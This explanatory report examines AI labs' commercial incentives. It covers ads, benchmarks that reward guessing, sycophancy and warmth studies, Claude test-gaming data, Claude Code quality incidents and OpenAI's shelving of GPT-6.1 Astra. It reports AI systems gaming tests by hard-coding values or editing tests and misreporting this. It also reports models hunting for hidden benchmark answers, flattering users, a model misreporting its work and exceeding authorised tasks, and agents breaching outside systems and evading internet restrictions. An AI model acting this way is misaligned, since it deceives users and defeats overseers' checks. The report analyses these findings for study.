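Until 2026, OpenAI had a financial reason to limit how much people used ChatGPT. Each answer cost money to produce, but subscribers paid the same monthly fee however many questions they asked, and OpenAI earned nothing directly from free users. It wanted subscribers to stay, but it didn't need them to talk for longer.

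Ads change this for the users who see them. In a hypothetical month, a million free users each have 20 conversations, and a tenth of those conversations show an ad worth two cents. OpenAI earns $40,000, or $44,000 if those users have 10% more conversations. The extra use is profitable only if answering costs less than the additional $4,000. But the company now has a reason to want longer and more frequent use, even from people who will never subscribe.

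OpenAI began testing ads in the United States early in 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which also put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion. That is at most about a dollar a year per user, and roughly 2% of the $50 billion annualised revenue reported for OpenAI in October. The incentive from ads is still small compared with that from subscriptions and business sales, but it is growing. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that ads will run in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers have used them. Ads appear only on the Free plan and the cheaper Go subscription, not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise.

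OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Benji Shomair, who runs its advertising business, lists the business's priorities as user trust, user value and then advertiser value, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. He says OpenAI has turned down advertising partners' requests that went too far. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a separate language model that interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction for the ad space. This account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't easily check it.

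If the separation between ads and answers works perfectly, it stops a shoe company from paying ChatGPT to recommend its shoes. But OpenAI could still choose a model that keeps people talking, because longer conversations leave more room for ads.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of ads because ads, even if they appeared separately from the answers, would give it an incentive to maximise how long people spent with Claude and how often they returned. It left open changing the policy later. Anthropic still needs consumers to come back because it sells personal subscriptions, but under a flat fee it doesn't earn more from each extra conversation.

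The company promoted its position with Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots for slipping ads into personal advice. Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and its daily users rose by 11% after the game, according to figures in AdExchanger. Some consumers may have switched because they wanted an assistant without ads, but a funny Super Bowl commercial could have attracted many of the new users whatever it promised. The figures also don't show how many stayed.

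## Do users choose the more accurate assistant?

OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o couldn't distinguish usefulness from flattery, but studies by outside researchers come closer to doing so. People seem to favour the better-informed assistant when they want a plain fact, but they tend to favour the one that takes their side when they want a verdict on their own behaviour, and many of them think it is being objective. An assistant that admits ignorance is also at a disadvantage because most of the tests labs use to compare models count "I don't know" as a failure.

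### Tests that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading helps hallucinations persist because it rewards guessing, as a multiple-choice exam does. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 points on average, while declining scores nothing. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right, however small.

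Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a software patch passes its tests. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Business buyers read benchmark scores too, so labs selling to either market have a reason to train models to guess.

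Kalai and two of his three co-authors work at OpenAI. They propose telling the model, in each question, how confident it should be before it answers, and penalising errors to match. If the threshold is *t*, an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects this score from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The result is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points. (The paper prints two, but its own formula gives three.) A model that is 60% sure now expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from guessing, so it does better to decline:

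| Model's confidence | Expected score from guessing, ordinary grading | Expected score from guessing, errors cost three points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 0.40 | −1.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks. They think a separate hallucination test would achieve little, because a model trained to do well on it would lose points on all the tests that reward guessing. An explicit confidence threshold could also let one model serve very different customers. A quiz app could ask for its best guess, while a pharmacy could ask it to answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

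OpenAI's blog post about the paper compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model's accuracy was two percentage points higher, but the newer one made only about a third as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost three, the older model would score −201 per 100 questions and the newer one −56.

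### Would consumers leave a cautious assistant?

Wei Xing, the Sheffield researcher, replied that a fix like this would ruin ChatGPT as a consumer product. He conservatively estimates that an honest assistant would have to decline 30% of questions, and people used to confident answers would leave. Estimating confidence also takes extra computing, and a lab can't easily recover that cost from consumers who pay little or nothing. He expects customers to pay for caution where errors are expensive, as in medicine or finance. If he is right, labs will fix hallucinations for businesses and leave them in consumer apps.

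The 30% is an assumption that Xing derives from the paper's analysis of rare facts. Kalai and colleagues don't estimate how often an assistant would have to decline. They give a hypothetical example in which a base model would get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them appeared only once in the training data, but few people ask a chatbot for a stranger's birthday. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Search Arena* that only 19.3% of people's requests to assistants with web search were simple factual lookups. An assistant could decline all of them and still answer more than 80% of requests.

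Other requests involve facts too. Someone who wants a travel plan needs the right opening hours, but the assistant can leave out or flag the hours it isn't sure of and still write the plan. Kalai and colleagues note that a model can hedge, omit details or ask a question. For example, it might say "sometime in autumn" when it can't give the exact date. Xing's argument is strongest against an assistant that can only answer or refuse.

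Xing also has little evidence that users would leave. He describes an air-quality project in Salt Lake City where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings than with displays that made readings look certain, but people checking a pollution reading aren't choosing between assistants.

ChatGPT continued to gain users after GPT-5 became the default, but this is a weak test of Xing's prediction. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so the 52% refusal rate on it doesn't measure how often ordinary users met a refusal, and ChatGPT can search the web when the model can't answer on its own. A lab could test the prediction properly by giving random groups of users different confidence thresholds and comparing how many still used the assistant three months later.

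The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* takes the opposite view of demand, arguing that whoever builds a chatbot that admits ignorance will win an enormous market, and that labs have neglected the problem because they were busy competing. It also doubts that better grading will be enough, since a model facing an unfamiliar kind of question may not detect that it can't answer reliably. That would explain why hallucinations persist even if consumers would pay to be rid of them. But the newsletter has no data on demand either, and subscriptions don't provide any because they bundle better models with higher usage limits.

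The claim that businesses would pay for caution also needs qualifying, because how much caution a user should want depends on what is at stake rather than who is paying. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the user should want the assistant to answer only when it is at least 75% confident. A parent asking about a child's medicine should want more caution than a company asking for ten advertising slogans.

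### People like being told they are right

Some of the best evidence about users' preferences comes from studies of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer that agrees with them over a correct one. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues extended the question to personal advice, where there is usually no known correct answer to check against.

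Researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled that all of these posters had. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or sided with the forum. In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

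For the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers randomly instructed the model to treat each person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse. The table gives the estimated effect of approval on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real dispute, live chat (800 people) |
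|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Approval also affected what people wrote when Cheng and colleagues asked them for a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

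In the live chat, the assistant's approval raised people's average rating of how likely they were to return by 13%, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. This implies that people whom the assistant had criticised still gave an average rating of roughly 4.7, so they were more inclined than not to use it again. A difference this small can matter a great deal to a lab comparing two versions across millions of users, but much less to one person deciding whether to cancel.

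The comparison is also more extreme than the choice users normally face. One assistant approved of everything and the other condemned everything. Cheng and colleagues explain that there was no balanced version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so the critical assistant may sometimes have been unfair, and some people may have rated it lower for that. The imagined disputes avoid part of this problem because the forum had already judged them. In all three experiments, people said whether they would return, but nobody checked whether they did.

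Participants may not have thought they were choosing comfort over accuracy. Many called the approving assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint of the same title that people praised the objectivity of both assistants about equally often. Showing users the difference might change their choice if they want honest advice and mistake flattery for it, but it won't if they just want approval.

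The preprint suggests that preferences may shift once people recognize the sycophancy, much as they stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. At the end of the live-chat study, the researchers told participants which kind of assistant they had used, but everyone had already given their ratings. The researchers could have tested the idea with one more question, by asking participants again whether they would return.

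Labelling advice as AI-written doesn't seem to make flattering advice less influential. People trusted the advice less and rated it lower when they believed it came from an AI, but it swayed their judgement just as much. A useful warning would probably have to be about the flattery itself.

### Citations that users don't check

Miroyan and colleagues studied a different shortcut, using a version of LM Arena in which both models could search the web. They collected 12,652 votes in the spring of 2025 and estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning.

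Longer answers won more often, and so did answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to read the cited pages and judge whether they supported the claims. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a lead of one unit on the study's scale gives a winning chance of:

1/(1 + e^−0.29) ≈ 57%

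The result for irrelevant citations is also 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect in either direction.

The study shows only a correlation, and an answer with many irrelevant links may be better in other ways. A claim can also be true even if the linked page doesn't support it. But if users vote for answers because of the links, a lab that trains on those votes will reward a useless link almost as much as a useful one. A business that chooses a research tool by how well sourced its reports look could make the same mistake.

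In the same project, Miroyan and colleagues also found evidence on the other side when they had users of a general chat site compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, with the citations hidden. Across 544 comparisons, users showed no overall preference, but they favoured the version with search on factual lookups. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if users had no preference on those questions. The researchers attribute the search version's advantage to its precise dates, names and statistics.

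They didn't check whether those details were correct, so users may have chosen answers for their precision and got accuracy as a by-product. Still, when no links were shown, users preferred the version with better access to the facts on factual questions. Length also influenced their choices less than half as much on factual lookups as it did overall, since padding impresses people less when they know what a good answer should contain.

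### What a warm tone costs

Labs also tune assistants to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this affects accuracy. They took real chatbot conversations, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and retrained models the same questions about medicine, general knowledge, common myths and conspiracy theories.

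The warm models got 7.43 percentage points more answers wrong on average. The gap was 8.6 points on medical questions, 11 points when the user stated a false belief (for example, asking for the capital of France and suggesting London), and 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad. An assistant may therefore be least reliable with the people who most need good advice.

Models trained on the same conversations in a cold style had error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals, so retraining alone can't explain the warm models' mistakes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smallest, so a buyer who compared only those scores would have missed the problem.

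Ibrahim and colleagues measured errors, not what users prefer, so their results don't show that warmth attracts users. Cheng and colleagues did vary the tone in their first experiment, making some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. After a single reply, the friendly tone had no significant effect on whether people said they would return, while approval made them more likely to say they would. Tone may matter more with longer use, since people in the month-long MIT experiment spent slightly more time each day with the engaging voice than with the neutral one. Still, a lab that makes its assistant warmer to get return visits may be giving up accuracy for very few extra visits.

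Businesses can cause the same failure by telling a model to be warm. In their preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues gave two models that instruction without changing their training. The damage was smaller and less consistent than with training, but when users held false beliefs, errors still rose by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in the other. An insurer that tells its claims assistant to be caring and supportive could get more wrong answers from a model that did well in the lab's own tests.

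### Do employees choose differently?

These studies didn't compare employees with consumers, but there is little reason to think people want approval less when they use an assistant at work. A manager who asks whether she was fair to a difficult colleague is in much the same position as the people in the live-chat experiment. If the assistant says she was fair, she will probably rate it well, and her employer may later have to deal with the colleague's complaint.

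Whether the user can check the answer probably matters more. A consumer whose router still doesn't work after an hour of confident instructions can tell that the instructions failed, even with no employer checking them.

Employers can also run a trial before they choose an assistant, but the result depends on how they mark the answers. Suppose a company tries two assistants on the same 100 questions. The confident one answers them all and gets 80 right. The cautious one gets 76 right and 4 wrong, and declines the other 20. Staff give one point for every answer that seems correct and nothing for a refusal, and they take off three points for every error they notice:

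| Share of errors that staff notice | Confident assistant | Cautious assistant |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 80 | 76 |
| 50% | 60 | 72 |
| 100% | 20 | 64 |

The numbers are invented to illustrate how people who hate errors can still choose the assistant that makes more of them. The staff penalize every mistake they notice, but the confident assistant still scores higher if they notice fewer than about 31% of the mistakes. An error they miss earns a point as a correct answer instead of a penalty, while a refusal is always visible. The same arithmetic applies to a consumer trying out two apps at home.

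A company that lets its staff vote for their favourite assistant is likely to be near the top of the table. One that grades the answers against a key is at the bottom, where the cautious assistant wins easily. Asking experts which answer they prefer differs from grading against a key. When Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of their comparisons, the experts agreed with the original users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement probably arose because only the user knew what the question was for, which is a reason to have employees help write the key.

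Employees' tastes may also have less influence on the next model, because the labs don't normally train on business conversations. But a model that flatters a manager may still have been tuned partly on consumers' ratings.

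## When business customers complained, what did the labs change?

A lab that receives a complaint can choose to repair the failure or contain it. Between early 2025 and late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with four failures that mattered to business customers. The labs found two of them through their own tests before customers did.

### Coding models that gamed their tests

Before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it knew that the model gamed tests. The model sometimes wrote code that just returned the values the tests expected, or changed the tests to match its own output, usually after several attempts to solve the problem properly had failed. Anthropic described this in the model's system card, the report of test results that labs publish with a new model. It blamed reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results such as passing tests.

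User testing missed the behaviour because it was rare in normal use. Anthropic's automated classifiers found it in training transcripts, and the company changed the training before launch to try to fix it, calling the changes "partial mitigations". It left customers to contain the rest, advising them to ask for general solutions in their instructions and to watch for unexpected edits to test files.

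When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported how often each model gamed tests. The table uses figures that Anthropic later corrected:

| Tasks | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard problems like those used in training, judged by a classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| The same kind of problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% |
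| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to hard-code | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

The comparison in the first row favours the new models, so it may exaggerate what looks like an almost complete repair. Anthropic chose problems on which Sonnet 3.7 had already shown some tendency to cheat. Another model that cheated just as often overall might cheat less on them, because it would cheat on different problems.

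Of the tests in the table, the impossible tasks come closest to work that Anthropic hadn't trained against. Anthropic built them for Claude Code, its coding agent, and hid a flaw in each, such as a bug in a test, so that no honest solution could pass. Gaming fell by only about a third on these tasks. But when the prompt told the models not to hard-code and to report an infeasible task, the rate fell to 19% for Opus 4 and 7% for Sonnet 4. The same instruction had no effect on Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had partly fixed the failure and made it easier for customers to limit through prompts.

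Anthropic first published 5% for Opus 4 with that instruction, then found an error and raised the figure to 19%. A business relying on the original number would have expected about a quarter of the gaming that Anthropic measured.

The models also differed in what they told the user. In one impossible task, a test expected 0.152621 for an integral whose true value is about 0.8427. Sonnet 3.7 hard-coded the wrong value even when told not to, and described this as handling special cases for compatibility. Without that instruction, Opus 4 also forced the wrong value but told the user the test appeared to be incorrect. With it, Opus 4 left the correct code alone and reported the faulty test.

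Outside researchers have found a similar decline. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave models 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the tests. In the May 2026 revision, Sonnet 3.7 stood out for gaming tests on clearly specified problems, while later Anthropic reasoning models gamed tests less as they became more capable. Across all developers, however, there was no significant trend over time.

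They also tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in more detail. It hard-coded answers on 2.1% of the clearly specified problems. On another 20.7%, it wrote a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general, such as computing answers for small inputs but returning a fixed answer for large ones. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, did this on 0.7%. Most of Claude Code's shortcuts failed the visible tests, so a programmer would have noticed them, but on about 4% of the problems they passed them all. Gabor and colleagues don't count such shortcuts as reward hacking, because they may be the model's best effort, but the problem is the same for a customer who thinks the code is finished.

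Newer models solve more of the benchmark honestly, and Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that gaming may therefore have moved to harder tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran each model three times on 20 harder repair tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. He removed later versions of the code, blocked the network and let the models read files but not change them.

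Nearly every model looked for the official fix. Some searched the project's storage for deleted versions, tried to download the answer or scanned the whole disk. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark whose builders might have left the fix behind, then searched for it.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. In 60 runs, Gui flagged only one kind of behaviour, checking installed packages during a task about a broken build, which he regards as normal engineering. Even with no attempts in 60 runs, the true rate on such tasks could be as high as about 5%. Gui also didn't test an older Claude model or any OpenAI model. Because the models couldn't edit files, the experiment measures whether they look for answers, not whether they hard-code them.

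Test gaming became rarer on tasks that Anthropic hadn't trained against, though the early reductions were much smaller there than on tasks it had trained against. The evidence for Anthropic's newest models is encouraging but covers only some kinds of gaming.

Code can also hide its failures without gaming a test, as when a program fails to save a customer's record but reports success. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people for patterns like this. He found 0.435 serious cases per AI file and 0.242 per human file, a ratio of 1.8. Parris suspects that training rewards code that avoids visible crashes, but his comparison can't establish the cause or show whether newer models do better. He was also testing his own tool.

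### When Claude's answers got worse

Complaints were much more important when the quality of Claude's answers dropped. In August 2025, users began reporting poor responses, and Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that run its models, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains. The following spring, users of Claude Code complained for weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced those complaints to three changes in the product:

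| What went wrong | Began | Fixed or reversed | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4–18 September | 17 September |
| Stray foreign characters and syntax errors appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 17 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the model's choice of words | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 17 September |
| Claude Code used less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 23 April |
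| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 23 April |
| A length limit made Claude Code's work worse | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 23 April |

Anthropic took about five weeks to acknowledge the first bug in public. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quoted the notice on 9 September, which said the bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), engineers had identified the causes of all the reported problems by 12 September. Anthropic published its full explanation five days later.

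The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but 16% in its worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The phrase "a small percentage" of requests may have been accurate for most of the month, but someone who sends dozens of messages has many chances to hit a rare fault. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same faulty server, so some users were affected much more than the average suggests.

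In 2026, seven weeks passed between Anthropic's first change to Claude Code and the company's full explanation. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses Anthropic of silently degrading the product while users assumed the problem was their own. The accusation is too harsh about the first change, a lower reasoning setting, because Anthropic told users about it inside the product. It is fairer about the bug that erased earlier reasoning, although Anthropic didn't know about that bug at first.

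The delays also had a technical cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that each change affected different users at different times, so their reports didn't match. In both years, Anthropic initially had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

#### What customers' evidence contributed

Anthropic's tests missed the failures its users were reporting. In 2025, its evaluations didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users hadn't submitted as feedback. In 2026, neither its tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first.

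Anthropic gives much of the credit for finding the 2026 faults to people who used the feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. It doesn't credit logs from business customers in either post-mortem. An enterprise audit trail could have helped, but engineers found the faults with examples that people chose to share, and an individual subscriber could share one as easily as a bank could.

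Businesses that used Claude through other companies' clouds also had less to complain about. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service went to the wrong servers, and less than 0.0004% on Google's. In 2026, the API was unaffected, though developers who built agents with Anthropic's software kit had problems. Many of the complaints probably came from programmers who used Claude Code directly, some on personal plans and some at work. Anthropic compensated all subscribers by resetting their usage limits. It didn't offer the credits that a service-level agreement would provide.

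#### Repairs that uncovered other faults

The compiler bug shows how containment can hide a deeper problem. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. The following August, engineers corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast method for finding the most likely words, which now sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic repaired this by switching to an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

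The lower reasoning setting went through a similar sequence more quickly. Anthropic had introduced it because Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen, and tests suggested that quality would fall only slightly. When users said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic first added notices and a more visible control for changing the setting, but most users kept the default. Anthropic then restored the higher default for everyone, because users said they would rather choose lower effort for simple tasks.

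The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* connects the episode to an industry-wide shortage of computing power. Less reasoning uses less computing power, so Anthropic stood to gain from the change. But the company says it made the change because of long waits and usage limits, and that it never intentionally degrades its models. Reversing the change meant giving up the savings in computing power.

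Anthropic removed the six causes, but it was still slow to detect such problems. After the 2025 failures, it promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the systems customers use. Just over six months later, a new bug passed human review, automated review and several kinds of testing. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed its reasoning hid the bug in most sessions when engineers tested it. The length limit also passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them.

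Willison (2026) notes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that two months of complaints about Claude Code's quality turned out to be based on real problems. Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use the public version and that it will test every change to Claude Code's hidden instructions more broadly. If these checks work, they should catch the next such problem sooner.

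### Engineers and fixed rules for unreliable agents

Some business agents are unreliable from the start. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic become AI consultants* reported in February 2026 that the retailer Fnac had tested OpenAI and Google models for customer support, but the agents kept mixing up serial numbers. The system reportedly worked only after AI21 Labs, another AI company, helped. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of engineers to adapt models to customers' data and build agents for them. It already had about 60 such engineers and more than 200 people in technical support. Anthropic also worked directly with customers.

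Giving Fnac's agent a reliable way to look up serial numbers fixes that agent, but the underlying model may still mix up numbers for the next retailer. Lab engineers who work with a customer may see failures that normal data terms would keep from the lab, but other customers benefit only if the lab uses what those engineers learn to improve the model.

Most customers can't expect this much attention. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's applied AI team, which supports business deployments, grew fivefold in two years, while the company's business customers increased from fewer than 1,000 to more than 300,000. The number of customers per team member therefore rose at least sixtyfold. Anthropic has partly addressed this through the consultancy Accenture, where 30,000 professionals have trained on Claude.

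Vendors can also use a fixed rule for a step instead of leaving it to the model. The Information reported in December 2025 that Vivint, a home-security company, had told its Salesforce agent to send a satisfaction survey after every customer conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't. Salesforce and Vivint solved the problem with a fixed trigger that sent the survey automatically.

Suppose an agent has to make five decisions correctly and gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the task correctly is:

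0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

If the vendor replaces two of the five decisions with rules that always work, only three depend on the model, and the chance of success rises to 0.95³ ≈ 86%. The lab could get the same result by raising the model's accuracy on all five decisions to 97%, since 0.97⁵ is also about 86%. A customer who looks only at completed tasks can't tell these two changes apart.

Vivint's trigger reduces missed surveys even when nobody checks, so it repairs Vivint's problem, but it only contains the model's unreliable instruction-following. It may still be the best answer for a business, because a rule costs little and is easy to test. However, a rule only works for decisions that someone can write down in advance, such as sending a survey after every call, and not for judgments such as whether an unusual complaint deserves a refund.

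It also means the lab gets fewer complaints, so it is under less pressure to fix the weakness for everyone. Rabanser and colleagues measured small gains in overall reliability over two years, which suggests that labs still had much of this work to do.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the model didn't accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions.

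The model was better than GPT-6 Astra in other ways. It wrote better, handled complex tasks with less help and was less likely to stop before finishing, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the company has to balance keeping an agent within its limits against letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. If an agent asks for permission too often, it leaves work unfinished, but if it never asks, it may use an outside service unsafely.

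No customer had complained about GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI never released it, but expected complaints could still have influenced that decision. Business customers want agents that respect their permissions and report honestly, but they also want agents that finish difficult jobs, and GPT-6.1 was better at that. OpenAI announced the decision at an awkward time to disappoint the people who build on its models. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the company's annual developer conference was the next day.

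OpenAI was also under political and legal pressure. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems that summer, and days earlier the company had paused some training after another agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 was a separate matter. None of the press accounts mentions a regulator ordering OpenAI to hold the model back.

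Internal safety rules are the best-supported explanation for the decision. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done. It had also scored worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The decision fits OpenAI's promise, made after the 2025 sycophancy episode, to treat deception and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch.

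However, the explanation comes from OpenAI, and outside pressure may affect how strictly a company applies its own rules. In December 2025, executives overruled their staff over GPT-5.2. The public record doesn't show whether they would have released GPT-6.1 if it had produced the same test results then, before the summer's break-ins and the Senate hearing.

Shelving the model only contained the failure, but OpenAI said it would investigate what had caused the decline and hoped to reuse the underlying model. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with wider monitoring and tighter filters for dangerous requests, which are both containment measures. The article also reports better results on professional and scientific tasks at a lower cost, but gives no figures on whether the new model deceives users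 less or stays within its limits more often. OpenAI may have repaired those failures too, but the better scores aren't enough to tell, because GPT-6.1 had also become more capable.

### Why did the labs fix these failures?

Labs may fix a failure because customers complain, because their researchers care about it, or because the fix also makes the model more capable. These motives often lead to the same change.

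Test gaming can decline as models become more capable, without anyone working on it. A hypothetical model that can solve 60% of its tasks, and cheats on exactly half of the rest, cheats on 20% overall. A later version that can solve 90% cheats on only 5%, although it still cheats on half of the tasks it can't solve.

*SpecBench* (2026) provides some evidence for this effect. It compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on tests they couldn't. Almost all the models did well on the visible tests. The stronger models lost fewer points on the hidden tests, but even the strongest scored lower on them. The comparison used a general knowledge test as a rough measure of ability, so it can't separate capability from other improvements in newer models.

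Anthropic's impossible tasks avoid this problem because even a more capable model can't solve them honestly. The fall from 78% to 51% must have come from a change in what the models did when stuck. Better coding alone can't explain it, though recognising faulty tests better might have helped.

Anthropic made its first changes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet before launch, so customer complaints cannot have prompted them. The company may still have had a commercial motive. It sells heavily to programmers, and VentureBeat cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that it had 54% of the business coding market in late 2025. Researchers may have cared about test gaming for its own sake, but the company also had a financial reason to support them, because its customers wanted working code.

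The Claude Code episode is the clearest evidence that complaints caused a change. Anthropic's tests had supported the lower reasoning setting, but the company reversed its decision when users objected. However, users were asking for a more capable product, so the case doesn't show that a lab would act on complaints if the fix made its product seem worse.

VentureBeat argues that safety work produces the reliability businesses want, because the monitoring that catches deception also catches inconsistent behaviour. It quotes GitLab, a software company that evaluated Claude and praised it for limiting "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". The argument is plausible, but a testimonial doesn't show whether GitLab would have accepted a less capable model in return for those limits.

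GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative because OpenAI's motives conflicted. The model was better at finishing work but worse at respecting limits, and OpenAI gave up a planned release because it didn't respect limits well enough. To find out whether OpenAI then fixed this problem, and whether the fix made the model worse at finishing work, outsiders would need GPT-6.2's rate of unfinished tasks and its results on the two safety evaluations that GPT-6.1 did worse on.

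## What has forced repairs in consumer products?

Unlike the programmers who saw that Claude Code had got worse and complained, people who develop a delusion while talking to a chatbot often can't see the problem, and they may use the chatbot more. Pressure to fix this failure therefore has to come mainly from others, such as relatives, journalists, courts and the lab's own staff. OpenAI made large changes for these users between August and October 2025, when it also faced its first wrongful-death lawsuit over ChatGPT.

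### What changed for users in distress

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. In mental health emergencies, GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards than GPT-4o did, according to the company's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). OpenAI then retrained GPT-5 and released the new version on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

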